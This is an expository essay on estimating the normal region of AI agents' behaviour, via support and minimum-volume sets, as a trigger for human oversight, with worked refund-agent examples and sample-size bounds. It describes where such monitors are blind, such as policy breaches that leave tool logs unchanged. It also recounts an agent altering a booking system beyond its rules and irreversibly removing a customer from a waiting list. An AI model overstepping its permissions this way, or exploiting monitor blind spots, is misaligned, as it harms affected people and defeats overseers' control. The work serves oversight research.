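# Estimating the region of normal behavior of AI agents as a trigger for human oversight

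## Agent behavior as data, and the case for an alarm on leaving the normal region

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps by calling software tools, reading the results and choosing what to do next. Most current agents have a large language model at their core, and companies use them for work such as coding, scheduling and customer service. An overseer, whoever is responsible for the agent's actions, usually cannot review them all. One proposal borrows from anomaly detection, the branch of statistics that looks for observations unlike those collected before. The overseer gathers records of past behavior, estimates the region in which that behavior normally falls, and calls for human review when the agent leaves it.

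The proposal's success depends on how well anyone can estimate that region and on whether leaving it is informative. Both depend on what the records contain.

### What a run contains

A run, also called a "trajectory" or "trace", is the record of one task from start to end. It lists the agent's actions, the arguments it passed with each action, and what each action returned. For example, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates customer service at a shop with 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent serves customers played by a second language model, and seven of its fifteen tools change the shop's database.

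*LifeMem* (2026) reproduces a complete run from this shop. A customer gives a name and postcode and wants to return a kettle and a wall clock. The agent first calls a tool that finds the customer's identifier from the name and postcode. Its second call fetches the order. Its third call, the only one that changes data, requests the return, giving the order number, the two item numbers and the payment method for the refund. The agent then tells the customer that the request has gone through.

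The overseer's log doesn't need to include all of this. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, has fields for a tool call's arguments, identifier and result. But its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* make recording messages to and from the model optional, with a warning that they probably contain personal data. *TraceAegis* (2025), a detector for agents, uses only the inputs, outputs and order of tool calls, which an operator can collect at the network gateway without access to the agent's prompts or reasoning.

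A log of tool calls can omit important behavior. The shop's policy requires the customer to confirm a return before the agent requests it. An agent that doesn't ask for confirmation can make the same three calls and leave the database in the same state as one that does, so the log doesn't show the breach. Yao and colleagues point out that their automatic scoring can also pass such a run.

### From a run to a point

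Statistical methods for estimating regions need points in a space, but runs are texts of varying length. A feature map is a rule that turns each run into a list of d numbers, so the methods can treat the run as a point in d-dimensional space.

Suppose an agent handles refunds for a shop of this kind, and its operator has logged 10,000 runs. A very simple feature map with d = 2 sends a run with m tool calls, w of which change data, to the point (m, w/m). The kettle-and-clock run maps to (3, 0.33). A run in which the agent gets stuck and refunds thirty orders in forty calls maps to (40, 0.75). Ordinary refunds would presumably cluster at few calls and a modest share of changes, and the stuck run would be far from that cluster.

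Even this map depends on how each tool is classified. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents in business software, has a similar three-step return in which the agent authenticates the customer, inspects the order and processes the return. It classifies authentication as a call that writes data, so the same kind of task would fall at (3, 0.67). If an operator relabeled one tool halfway through the year, the whole cloud of points would shift without any change in the agent's behavior.

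The two features also leave out most of the important details of a refund, such as its size and who received it. A refund to the wrong person's card still has the feature values (3, 0.33). Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, argues that attacks on agents mostly change the content of calls and leave their outward structure intact. To capture that content, Zavrak uses text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes from passages so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Each call is represented by 768 numbers, 384 for its arguments and 384 for its response, with each text cut to 512 characters before embedding.

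The operator can average these lists over all calls in a run, which gives one point per run regardless of the run's length. The refund agent's 10,000 runs then become 10,000 points in a space with d = 768. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) used this kind of averaging in its first attempt at a detector.

This second description keeps far more of the content, but a reviewer who can make sense of "forty calls" cannot make sense of a high value in coordinate 212. Averaging also shrinks the effect of a single odd call. In a run of m calls, that call moves the point by only 1/m of its difference from an ordinary call, which is 2.5% for forty calls. Neither description records the sequence of calls, so an agent that pays before checking the order lands on the same point, or very nearly, as one that checks first.

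### Measuring the errors of an alarm

Most detectors give each run a score, higher for runs that look less normal, and flag the run when its score passes a threshold. Suppose the refund agent completes another 10,000 runs, and a careful reader of all of them would find that 100 need oversight. The other 9,900 count as normal here, even if some look odd. The detector flags 80 of the 100 runs that need oversight and 99 of the 9,900 normal runs.

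Its false-alarm rate, the share of normal runs that it flags, is 99/9,900, or 1%. Its detection rate, the share of runs needing oversight that it flags, is 80%. Its precision, the share of alarms that are true, is 80 out of 179, or about 45%. Precision answers the question a reviewer actually faces on opening a flagged run, and it depends on how common trouble is. If only 10 of the 10,000 runs had needed oversight, the same detector would have raised about 100 false alarms and 8 true ones, for a precision of 7%. Write π for the share of runs that need oversight, D for the detection rate and F for the false-alarm rate. Then

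precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F).

Researchers often report a fourth number, the AUROC, because it doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen abnormal run above a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting half. If three normal runs score 1, 2 and 4 and two abnormal runs score 3 and 5, the abnormal run scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A detector that scores at random has an AUROC of 0.5.

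The AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no operator would use, so two detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently in practice. Suppose one detector scores half of the abnormal runs above every normal run and cannot tell the other half from normal runs. It has an AUROC of 0.75 and catches about half of the abnormal runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. A second detector that scores every abnormal run above the lowest-scoring three quarters of normal runs and below the rest also has an AUROC of 0.75, but it catches no abnormal runs at that false-alarm rate.

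### Why overseers want such an alarm

At five minutes per run, which seems optimistic for long runs, reading 10,000 runs takes about 830 hours, while reading the 179 flagged runs takes about 15. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) treats human attention as the scarce resource, because one person may be able to supervise one agent in detail, but not hundreds. The problem is then to decide which agents deserve scrutiny, and Foster names anomaly detection among the relevant fields.

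Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion from philosophy in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of items of its owner's correspondence an hour. If the owner approves each action, she might as well not have delegated the work, but if she only checks overall patterns occasionally, she learns of some harms after they have built up. They propose that people set conditions in advance under which the agent must hand over to a human. Leaving the normal region is a natural candidate for such a condition.

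Official guidance already includes alarms for abnormal agent behavior. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies, warns that agents can outpace human monitoring and recommends anomaly detection, using rules or "behavioural baselines", to trigger alerts or pauses. In Singapore, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) calls continuous human oversight of all agent work impractical at scale. It lists outlier detection as one source of alerts and suggests that high-priority alerts could halt the agent until a person has reviewed them.

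Halting an agent during a run is harder than classifying finished runs. Zavrak's detector classifies a session once all its calls are complete, which suits audits and investigations. *TrajAD* (2026) checks periodically during a run and stops it before the next step if something looks wrong. In the two-feature example, an unfinished refund with one look-up and no changes so far is at (1, 0). Finished refunds are seldom at that point, so the operator needs a separate estimate of the normal region for unfinished runs.

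Overseers want a filter because their attention is scarce, and the reason to train it only on normal runs is that labeled failures are scarce too. An operator with plenty of labeled failures could train an ordinary classifier to tell good runs from bad ones, as Zavrak does with a main dataset of 605 benign sessions and 3,797 attacked ones. All three kinds of attack in that dataset tamper with a tool's input, its output, or both. A shop with a new refund agent has no comparable data, and *TrajAD* finds a general lack of datasets that contrast normal runs with anomalous ones.

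More labeling would only partly fill the gap, because some failures haven't happened yet. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an assistant whose user wanted places in gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. ASD (2026) linked the case to specification gaming, where an agent achieves the stated objective in a way that conflicts with what the user intended. Examples of tampered tool calls would have helped little in detecting this failure. As Foster observes, an agent composes its course of action while it runs, so nobody can inspect a complete list of its possible behaviors beforehand. A one-class detector doesn't need such a list, because it trains only on normal examples. It raises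 the alarm for any behavior outside the normal region, including behavior nobody anticipated.

### The problem as Devroye and Wise posed it

Deciding from a new observation whether a system is still behaving normally is a statistical problem much older than language models. Devroye and Wise (1980), in *Detection of Abnormal Behavior Via Nonparametric Estimation of the Support*, started from n independent observations X₁, …, Xₙ of a system in its normal condition, all from one unknown distribution on d-dimensional space. The support S of that distribution is the smallest closed region that contains all of its probability. If S were known, any new observation outside it could be classified as abnormal, because normal behavior falls there with probability zero.

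Nobody has S in hand, so Devroye and Wise estimated it from the data. Draw a ball of radius ε around every past observation and take all the balls together:

Sₙ = B(X₁, ε) ∪ B(X₂, ε) ∪ … ∪ B(Xₙ, ε).

The alarm goes off when the new point lies outside Sₙ, meaning it is more than ε from every previously observed point. The method requires no assumptions about what abnormal behavior looks like and very few about the shape of normal behavior.

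For the refund agent, this method depends heavily on the feature map. The number of calls ranges from one to perhaps fifty, while the share of calls that change data ranges from zero to one. With ε = 1, a past run at (4, 0.25) covers a new one at (4, 1), in which every call changed data, because the two are only 0.75 apart. The operator therefore has to rescale the features first, and decide how much to scale each one by judging which differences matter.

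The rule tests each run separately, so a hundred successive runs from a sparse part of the region raise no alarm, although together they would be strong evidence that something had changed. The support also includes everything that can happen, so a single freak run in the log gets its own ball, and later runs like it pass. Much later work therefore estimates a minimum-volume set, the smallest region that holds a chosen share α of normal runs, and accepts false alarms on the remaining 1 − α.

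### Five premises

The case for the alarm, as applied to agents, needs all of the following to be true.

1. Some feature map makes normal runs concentrate in a region that is small compared with the space of everything the agent could do.
2. An operator can estimate that region from a number of runs that it can realistically collect. For the refund agent, that number is 10,000, whether d is 2 or 768.
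3. The operator can set the false-alarm rate at a chosen value 1 − α, and the rate stays there once the agent is at work among changing customers, tools and model versions.
4. Runs that need oversight mostly fall outside the region.
5. The alarms are few enough, and informative enough, for reviewers to act on them.

The first three premises concern normal runs, and an operator can largely check them on its own logs. All three could hold even if the alarm were useless. For example, a rule that ignored the agent's behavior and flagged one run in a hundred at random would always have a false-alarm rate of 1%, but its detection rate would also be 1%. The alarm therefore also needs premise 4, which links unusual behavior to bad behavior. This premise is harder to check because it concerns bad runs, and the operator is assumed to have few or no examples of them. It can fail in the case of the refund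 issued without the customer's confirmation, because if the log holds only tool calls, that run can look identical to the proper ones. Premise 5 concerns the reviewers' limited time and the value of π, which the operator usually doesn't know.

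## Support, density level sets and minimum-volume sets

Devroye and Wise tried to estimate the whole support of normal behavior. Later methods mostly estimate a smaller region, either a density level set or a minimum-volume set. Suppose for now that the operator knows the distribution of normal runs exactly, so that we can set aside the errors that come from a finite log. It still isn't obvious which region the alarm should use.

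### Definitions

P is the distribution of normal runs in feature space, so P(G) is the share of normal runs that fall in a region G. The size of G is μ(G), where the reference measure μ is usually ordinary volume (length when d = 1, area when d = 2). The density f(x) is the probability per unit of μ near the point x.

A density level set {f > γ} contains every point where the density f exceeds a chosen level γ. In *Mass Volume Curves and Anomaly Ranking*, Clémençon and Thomas (2017) write the support as {f > 0}, the level set at γ = 0. In ordinary cases, this set differs from Devroye and Wise's closed region only along the boundary.

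A minimum-volume set starts from a share of runs instead of a density. Scott and Nowak (2006), in *Learning Minimum Volume Sets*, define it as

G\*_α = arg min {μ(G) : P(G) ≥ α}.

In words, it is the smallest region that holds at least a share α of normal runs.

Infinitely many regions hold any given share of the probability, so requiring the smallest one determines the answer. For a standard Gaussian (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) and α = 0.95, the half-line below 1.645 and the interval from −1.96 to 1.96 both hold 95% of the probability. The half-line is infinitely long, while the interval has length 3.92, the shortest of any region that holds 95%. In higher dimensions, the minimum-volume sets of a Gaussian are ellipsoids.

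Minimum-volume sets are nearly the same thing as density level sets. Imagine a region that includes a patch with density 0.1 and leaves out a patch with density 0.3. Trading the sparse patch for a piece of the dense one a third of its size keeps the same probability inside and makes the region smaller, so the original region wasn't a minimum-volume set. The best region therefore takes in points in order of density, from the highest down, until it holds α of the probability. Scott and Nowak state this as a lemma. If P has a density, there is a level γ_α such that

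{f > γ_α} ⊂ G\*_α ⊂ {f ≥ γ_α}.

If the points with density exactly γ_α have zero volume, all three sets coincide. They can differ when the density has a plateau at that level. For example, if the density is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and α = 0.9, then γ_α = 1. The set on the left is empty, the set on the right is the whole interval, and every region of length 0.9 within the interval is a minimum-volume set. Clémençon and Thomas rule this out by requiring a bounded density with no flat parts. The minimum-volume set is then unique, up to pieces of zero volume, and has probability exactly α.

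The region can consist of several separate pieces. Suppose that 70% of the refund agent's runs are refunds and 30% are exchanges. The number of calls follows a Gaussian with mean 4 for refunds and mean 12 for exchanges, both with a standard deviation of 1. For simplicity, the number of calls can take any real value. For α = 0.95, the minimum-volume set consists of two intervals, one from 1.9 to 6.1 and one from 10.3 to 13.7, with a total length of 7.7. The shortest single interval that holds 95% of runs has length 11.2 and includes runs of eight calls, which hardly ever occur. The mean number of calls over all runs is 6.4, which is just outside the minimum-volume set, so a run with that value would raise the alarm.

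### Choosing α instead of a density level

Given the lemma, an operator could specify the region with either γ or α. Scott and Nowak prefer α, because the operator doesn't know the density and has no natural scale for it. If one feature is the size of a refund, a density of 0.002 when refunds are measured in dollars becomes 0.00002 when they are measured in cents. A level that works in dollars could therefore exclude every run if the log switched to cents. The minimum-volume set would stay the same, because multiplying every region's size by the same constant doesn't change which region is smallest.

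With many features, density levels are impossible to judge by eye. For example, a standard Gaussian in 768 dimensions has a maximum density of about 3 × 10⁻³⁰⁷. α is easier to choose because 1 − α is the target false-alarm rate in any dimension. An operator with 10,000 runs a month and enough reviewers for 100 false alarms a month can set α = 0.99 without knowing anything about f.

### Why the support is a poor target

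Setting α = 1 makes the region the whole support, so the target false-alarm rate is zero. But a single abnormal run in the log then lets later runs like it pass, and longer logs contain more abnormal runs. Suppose that once in 100,000 runs the refund agent gets into a loop like the one that refunded thirty orders. A log of 10,000 runs has about a 10% chance of containing such a loop, while a log of ten million would contain about a hundred.

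Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model may respond safely throughout a small beta test and still reveal dangerous information somewhere among billions of requests. They forecast such behaviors across up to three orders of magnitude more queries. So as the log grows, the observed support includes more of the behavior an overseer would want to know about. By contrast, a minimum-volume set with α = 0.99 leaves out the sparsest 1% of normal runs, so one stray run in 100,000 barely affects it.

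For an agent built on a language model, the literal support may include nearly every possible output. The model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. An exponential is never zero, so every token, and therefore every finite string, gets some probability. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, explain why training encourages this. The training loss for an observed word is minus the logarithm of its probability, which grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so a model avoids very large losses by giving every word a little probability. They describe the result as a mixture of the true distribution of language and a nearly uniform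 one.

A tool call of 200 tokens, each with a probability of one in ten thousand, has a probability of 10⁻⁸⁰⁰. Nobody will ever see it, but it belongs to the support. If the agent samples from the full softmax, the support contains every run that the agent's tools allow. An alarm for runs outside the support would then never go off, so its false-alarm rate and detection rate would both be zero.

Many systems sample from a truncated softmax distribution. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens at each step, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both set the probability of all other tokens to zero, so the extent of the support depends on k or p. In an example from Hewitt and colleagues, GPT-2 large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96 after the opening word "Donald". With p = 0.95, every other continuation is outside the support.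 Raising p to 0.97 brings at least one back in, even though the model is the same. An operator would hardly want the boundary between normal and abnormal behavior to depend on a sampler setting.

Lowering α below 1 fixes these problems, but the region can still include rare behavior, because density measures how tightly runs cluster and rare runs can cluster very tightly. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021) gives the example of an image of mostly black pixels with a few white ones. The white pixels look anomalous, but the density rule treats them as normal because they all fall in a tiny range of color values, and it flags a particular dark gray instead. A bug in an agent can produce a similar cluster. If 0.1% of runs hit the same bug and land within one ten-thousandth of the feature space, the density there is ten times the average over the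 space, and the minimum-volume set may well include those runs.

### When the minimum-volume set is the best alarm

Suppose that abnormal runs follow a probability distribution μ, for example the uniform distribution over some bounded region. An alarm that goes off outside G then has a detection rate of 1 − μ(G) and a false-alarm rate of 1 − P(G). The minimum-volume set G\*_α minimizes μ(G) subject to P(G) ≥ α, so no alarm with a false-alarm rate of at most 1 − α has a higher detection rate. In Scott and Nowak's hypothesis-testing terms, G\*_α is the acceptance region of the most powerful test of P against μ.

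Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, reach the same conclusion for density level sets. They start from the common idea that anomalies are "not concentrated" and turn it into a classification problem. Mix normal examples from P and artificial abnormal examples from μ in the proportion 1 to ρ. At a point x the probability that an example is normal is f(x) / (f(x) + ρ), which exceeds one half exactly when f(x) > ρ. The level set {f > ρ} is therefore the region where the best possible classifier answers "normal". Its overall error is

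(F + ρM) / (1 + ρ),

where F is the false-alarm rate and M is the share of examples from μ that the region lets through. If 1% of the refund agent's runs need oversight and they follow μ, then ρ = 0.01/0.99, and flagging runs with a density of about 0.0101 or less gives the fewest mistakes in total.

Choosing μ therefore means guessing what abnormal runs look like. Steinwart and colleagues stress that μ and ρ together model the anomalies, and that many popular methods, including those based on Gaussian mixtures and nearest neighbors, implicitly take μ to be uniform, so an operator who uses one makes this guess without noticing. The same guess can be built into evaluations. Clémençon and Thomas compare scoring rules by plotting the volume of the accepted region against the share of normal runs it holds. Their curve needs no abnormal examples because it uses ordinary volume in their place.

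Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove that ranking points by density gives the best possible AUROC if anomalies are uniformly distributed. Their derivation also covers other anomalies, provided the ratio of abnormal to normal density at a point depends only on the normal density there. This ratio must also rise as the normal density falls, or the ranking will be wrong. Both conditions hold, for example, if normal runs follow a round Gaussian and abnormal runs follow a wider one with the same center.

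When anomalies lean in one direction, a minimum-volume set can detect fewer of them than another region with the same false-alarm rate. Suppose that normal runs follow a standard Gaussian and abnormal runs follow the same distribution shifted up by 1. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the minimum-volume set puts the alarm on both tails and detects 17% of the abnormal runs. An alarm on the upper tail alone detects 26%, but the operator would have to know the direction of the shift to choose it.

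For the refund agent, a uniform μ over its two features would be an odd guess. If the number of calls ranges from 1 to 50, about 82% of the uniform distribution's weight falls on runs with more than ten calls. The alarm is then best at catching long runs, which suits an operator mainly worried about agents getting stuck in loops. It takes little account of refunds to the wrong card, which look like ordinary three-call runs. If the operator instead spreads μ evenly over the logarithm of the number of calls, only 41% of the weight falls on runs with more than ten. Taking logarithms when preparing the data therefore changes which runs count as abnormal.

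### The objection from coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh turn this observation into a general objection. They argue that whether an outcome is anomalous is a fact about the outcome, and that the numbers used to record it are only a representation. If two representations contain the same information, a detector with unlimited data and a perfect model should give the same verdicts on both. Alarms based on density break this principle. Let z = g(x) be new coordinates, where g is smooth and invertible. The density in the new coordinates is

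f_Z(g(x)) = f_X(x) / J(x),

where J(x) is the factor by which g stretches volume near x. Where g spreads points apart the density falls, and where it pushes them together the density rises.

The effect can reverse which runs trigger the alarm. Let a single feature x lie between 0 and 1 with density 2x, so the probability of a value below t is t². Take α = 0.9, and consider the same runs recorded as x, as u = x² and as v = x⁴.

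| Coordinate | Density | Smallest region that holds 90% | Where the alarm goes off |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2x | x ≥ 0.316 | x < 0.316 |
| u = x² | 1 | any region of length 0.9 | anywhere, as long as it covers 10% of runs |
| v = x⁴ | 1/(2√v) | v ≤ 0.81 | x > 0.949 |

In the coordinate x, low values are sparse, so a run at x = 0.2 triggers the alarm and a run at x = 0.97 doesn't. If the same two runs are recorded in v, the results are reversed. In u, the density is uniform, so there is no basis for preferring one region over another. All three alarms have a false-alarm rate of exactly 10%, and each coordinate can be converted into the others without losing information, so we can't determine which alarm is right from the log or the false-alarm rate.

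Operators often take the logarithm of a feature, and doing so can change which actions raise the alarm. Suppose that refunds have a median of $50 and that their natural logarithm follows a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. With α = 0.95, the normal region runs from about $1.30 to $259 if it is computed on the dollar amounts, and from about $7 to $355 if it is computed on their logarithms. A $300 refund therefore raises the alarm only on the dollar scale, and a $3 refund only on the logarithmic scale.

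Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues (2022) point out in *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* that a linear change, such as shifting or rescaling a feature, stretches volume by the same factor everywhere, so the ranking of points by density stays the same. The operator who had to rescale the number of calls before drawing Devroye and Wise's balls was therefore dealing with a weakness of the estimator, because the minimum-volume set itself doesn't depend on such rescaling.

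Nonlinear changes have no such limit. Le Lan and Dinh show that under mild conditions a suitable map makes any density uniform. The map replaces each coordinate with its cumulative probability given the coordinates before it, as u = x² does above. They also show that changing one coordinate can give each point x any desired density s(x), provided s is continuous and stays above some positive number. The change replaces the last coordinate x_d with the integral of f/s along that coordinate up to x_d. This stretches volume by f/s, so the new density is f divided by f/s, which equals s.

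Le Lan and Dinh prove that requiring the features to follow a standard distribution, such as a standard Gaussian, doesn't help either. In two or more dimensions, for any two points there is a continuous, invertible map that swaps their densities but leaves the overall distribution unchanged. The map rotates a neighborhood containing both points, and the rotation fades to nothing at the edge. The features still follow a standard Gaussian, but a point that was near the center can now be in the tail.

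The support doesn't have this problem, because a continuous, invertible map with a continuous inverse carries it to the support of the new distribution. Changing coordinates with such a map therefore doesn't change whether a run is inside the support. But if an agent samples from the full softmax, the support contains nearly every possible run.

How much this matters in practice depends on the coordinates people use. Kasieczka and colleagues trained two density-based detectors on two-dimensional Gaussian data, with anomalies shifted by 1 in each dimension. Both worked reasonably well in the original coordinates. Both failed after a change of coordinates made the normal data uniform, and after another nonlinear change they ranked the anomalies as especially normal. Kasieczka and colleagues call these examples contrived. With realistic measurements from particle collisions, the effect of changing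 coordinates was smaller, though not negligible. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) found that density scores seldom do much worse than rival methods on ordinary tables of data. Default coordinates often work, but the theory of minimum-volume sets doesn't explain why.

Records of tool calls are discrete. With three calls, for example, the share that change data can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Isolated points have no area, so if μ measures area, a region of size zero could hold every run. The natural μ is instead the number of distinct points, and relabeling them one for one does not affect the result. Le Lan and Dinh note that the result still depends on the choice of categories. Suppose a log sorts runs into refunds (60%), exchanges (25%), address changes (10%) and cancellations (5%). For α = 0.95, the smallest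 set of categories leaves out cancellations. If the log instead splits refunds by product into thirty categories of 2% each, the smallest set leaves out two kinds of refund, and cancellations count as normal.

### Stating the reference measure, and what remains of premise 1

Le Lan and Dinh trace the problem to the denominator of the density. A density is probability per unit of μ, and "ordinary volume" means something different in each coordinate system. If an operator fixes μ once, as a distribution over runs, and transforms it with every change of coordinates, the alarm stays the same, because the stretching factor appears in the densities of both the runs and μ and cancels in their ratio. In the example, let μ be uniform in x. In the coordinate u = x², the density of the runs is 1 and the density of μ is 1/(2√u). Their ratio is 2√u, which equals 2x, so the alarm again goes off below x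 = 0.316.

This answers the objection, but it requires the operator to assume a particular distribution of abnormal runs. Järve and colleagues call density-based detection "inherently space-dependent" and suggest that there may always be a space in which anomalies are uniform. Applying Le Lan and Dinh's construction to the anomalies instead of the normal data would often produce such a space. But this requires knowing the distribution of the anomalies, and an operator who knew that wouldn't need a one-class detector.

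The operator therefore has to justify μ without relying on the log of normal runs. The operator could generate reference runs, for example by letting a program choose tools and valid arguments at random in a copy of the shop. Steinwart and colleagues' method allows this because it needs only samples from μ, not a formula. This μ can be defined before anyone chooses features. But real failures may look nothing like random tool use. An agent that follows an attacker's instructions acts with a purpose, and so did the assistant that altered the booking system to reserve gym classes. The operator could instead collect known kinds of failure from similar agents and spread μ over variations of them, but this could miss kinds that nobody has seen.

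Even with μ fixed, the operator still has to choose the features. The cancellation works for invertible changes of coordinates, so it doesn't cover dropping a feature, which isn't invertible. If the features don't record whose card received the money, a refund to the wrong card looks the same as a proper one, whatever μ is. In *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning*, Amram, Letizia and Kuusela (2026) review methods for finding unexpected signals in physics data. They conclude that the choice of representation determines which anomalies an outlier detector can find, and they cite a proof that no statistical test has power against every alternative. Every choice of features and μ therefore leaves some failures undetectable, but an operator can try to make them the less harmful ones.

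Premise 1, that some feature map concentrates normal runs in a small region, is too easy to satisfy if taken literally. In the earlier example with density 2x, if we record each run as x¹⁰⁰ instead of x⁴, the smallest region that holds 90% of runs shrinks from length 0.81 to 0.005. The alarm still goes off on the same runs, those with x > 0.949. A small region is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a good alarm.

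Premise 1 requires the operator to choose a feature map and a reference measure μ in advance, for stated reasons. The size of the region then determines the detection rate for runs that follow μ, which is 1 − μ(G). The operator can estimate this rate by drawing runs from μ and counting how many fall outside the region. If 30% fall inside, the alarm would miss 30% of failures that follow μ. But the operator can then no longer check premise 1 entirely on its own logs, because the premise is no longer about normal runs alone. How much a small region helps depends on how closely μ resembles the runs that need oversight, which is largely the subject of premise 4.

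## Consistency: when the estimated region approaches the true one

An operator doesn't know the distribution P of normal runs, so it must estimate the minimum-volume set from a log of n runs. An estimator is consistent if its error goes to zero as n grows without limit. This is a minimal requirement, because an inconsistent estimator can stay wrong however long the operator collects data. Premise 2 requires more than consistency, since the refund agent's log has only 10,000 runs.

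The operator can estimate the region by taking the smallest one that contains a share α of the logged runs, but has to restrict the candidate regions in advance. Otherwise, with continuous features, the method could choose a region made up of only 9,900 points from a log of 10,000. That region contains 99% of the log and has zero area, yet almost every new run falls outside it. Gao, Shan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Volume Optimality in Conformal Prediction with Structured Prediction Sets* that if every region is a candidate, a method meant to work for every distribution can find only a trivial solution.

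### The empirical rule

Scott and Nowak start from a class 𝒢 of candidate sets, which the operator fixes before looking at the log. For the refund agent's two features, the candidates could be rectangles whose sides lie on a grid. With 45 grid lines per feature, there are 990 pairs of lines per feature and so 990² rectangles, or roughly a million.

For each candidate G, the operator computes P̂(G), the share of logged runs that fall inside it. It keeps the candidates whose share is at least α − φ, where φ is a tolerance, and chooses the smallest of them:

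Ĝ = arg min {μ(G) : G ∈ 𝒢, P̂(G) ≥ α − φ}.

The tolerance is there because sample shares differ from true shares by chance. If a single rectangle holds half of all normal runs, its share of 10,000 logged runs will be within one percentage point of 50% about 95% of the time. Among a million rectangles, some will be further off. A search for the smallest rectangle also tends to pick those that happen to contain more runs than they should. So φ has to cover the worst gap in the whole class. Scott and Nowak call φ a complexity penalty if, for every distribution P, the probability that any candidate's sample share misses its true share by more than φ is at most δ. For a finite class, they use

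φ = √[(ln |𝒢| + ln(2/δ)) / 2n].

φ depends on the number of candidates only through its logarithm, so a finer grid increases φ only slightly. At n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, φ is 0.030 with a million candidates and 0.035 with a billion.

Some natural classes are infinite, such as the class of all balls. For these, the relevant quantity is the VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), which measures how flexibly the sets in a class can separate points. It is the largest number V for which some V points can be placed so that the sets pick out every subset of them. Intervals on a line have V = 2, because an interval can contain both of two points, either one alone, or neither, but no interval contains the outer two of three points without the middle one. Gao, Shan and colleagues (2025) note in *Computing High-dimensional Confidence Sets for Arbitrary Distributions* that balls in d dimensions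 have V = d + 1.

A class with VC dimension V can divide n points in only about n^V ways, out of 2ⁿ conceivable ones. For a log of n runs, it therefore behaves much like a finite class with n^V members, and V ln n replaces ln |𝒢| in the penalty:

φ = √[32 (V ln n + ln(8/δ)) / n].

A finite VC dimension is sufficient for this kind of learning but not necessary. Convex sets have infinite VC dimension, yet *Learning Confidence Ellipsoids and Applications to Robust Subspace Recovery* (2025) gives a method that finds convex regions of nearly minimal volume, provided they aren't too elongated.

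### What the rule guarantees

Scott and Nowak's Theorem 3 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, two things hold together:

- the chosen set holds a true share P(Ĝ) of at least α − 2φ;
- its volume is no larger than that of the smallest candidate whose true share is at least α.

The proof assumes that every candidate's sample share is within φ of its true share, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The smallest candidate with a true share of at least α then has a sample share of at least α − φ, so the operator keeps it. The operator chooses the smallest candidate it kept, so the chosen set can't be larger than this one. The chosen set also has a sample share of at least α − φ, and its true share is at most φ lower, so its true share is at least α − 2φ.

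This argument doesn't depend on the shape of P, which can have several clusters, heavy tails or no density. But the theorem compares the chosen set with the best candidate in the class, which may be much larger than the true minimum-volume set if the class is a poor fit.

Solving for n gives the number of runs that guarantee a given accuracy with 95% confidence.

| Candidate sets | φ | Guaranteed share | Runs, from Theorem 3 and the penalties | Runs, from the published corollaries |
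|---|---|---|---|---|
| A million sets | 0.05 | α − 0.1 | 3,500 | 14,000 |
| A million sets | 0.005 | α − 0.01 | 350,000 | 1.4 million |
| Balls in ten dimensions | 0.05 | α − 0.1 | 2.1 million | 9.3 million |

The last column comes from the corollaries that Scott and Nowak give for such calculations. The corollaries are valid but give run counts about four times larger than necessary. Their exponents match those in Scott and Nowak's 2005 technical report, which defined the tolerance as φ/2. The journal version apparently kept these exponents after the definition changed.

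With the refund operator's 10,000 runs, φ is 0.030 for a million rectangles, and the guaranteed share is α − 0.059. For balls in ten dimensions, φ is 0.58, so α − 2φ is negative and the theorem gives no guarantee. For balls in the 768 dimensions of the embedded runs, guaranteeing even α − 0.1 would require about 190 million runs.

These upper bounds are loose, partly because they treat every candidate as if it held about half of the runs, where the sample share varies most by chance. The share varies much less for a set that holds 99% of normal runs. Bernstein's inequality, which accounts for this, bounds the worst gap among a million such sets at about 0.65 percentage points for 10,000 runs, compared with 3 points from the penalty. In an experiment with regions built from decision trees, Scott and Nowak had to multiply one of their penalties by 0.01 to get meaningful results. An operator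 who falls short of the numbers in the table may still have a good estimate, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The theorem also assumes that the operator can find the smallest set among those it keeps. A computer can check all of a million rectangles. For balls in many dimensions the task is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. One shortcut is to consider only balls centered on logged runs, which at most doubles the radius, but in ten dimensions doubling the radius multiplies the volume by 1,024. Gao and colleagues do better with an algorithm that returns an ellipsoid instead of a ball. The number of runs it needs grows with d², and the ellipsoid's volume can still exceed the best ball's by a factor that grows roughly as the exponential of √d.

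### Regions that come out too small

In Theorem 3, the region's volume is never too large, but the share of runs inside it can be as much as 2φ too low. The rule therefore tends to make the region too small, and each normal run left outside causes a false alarm.

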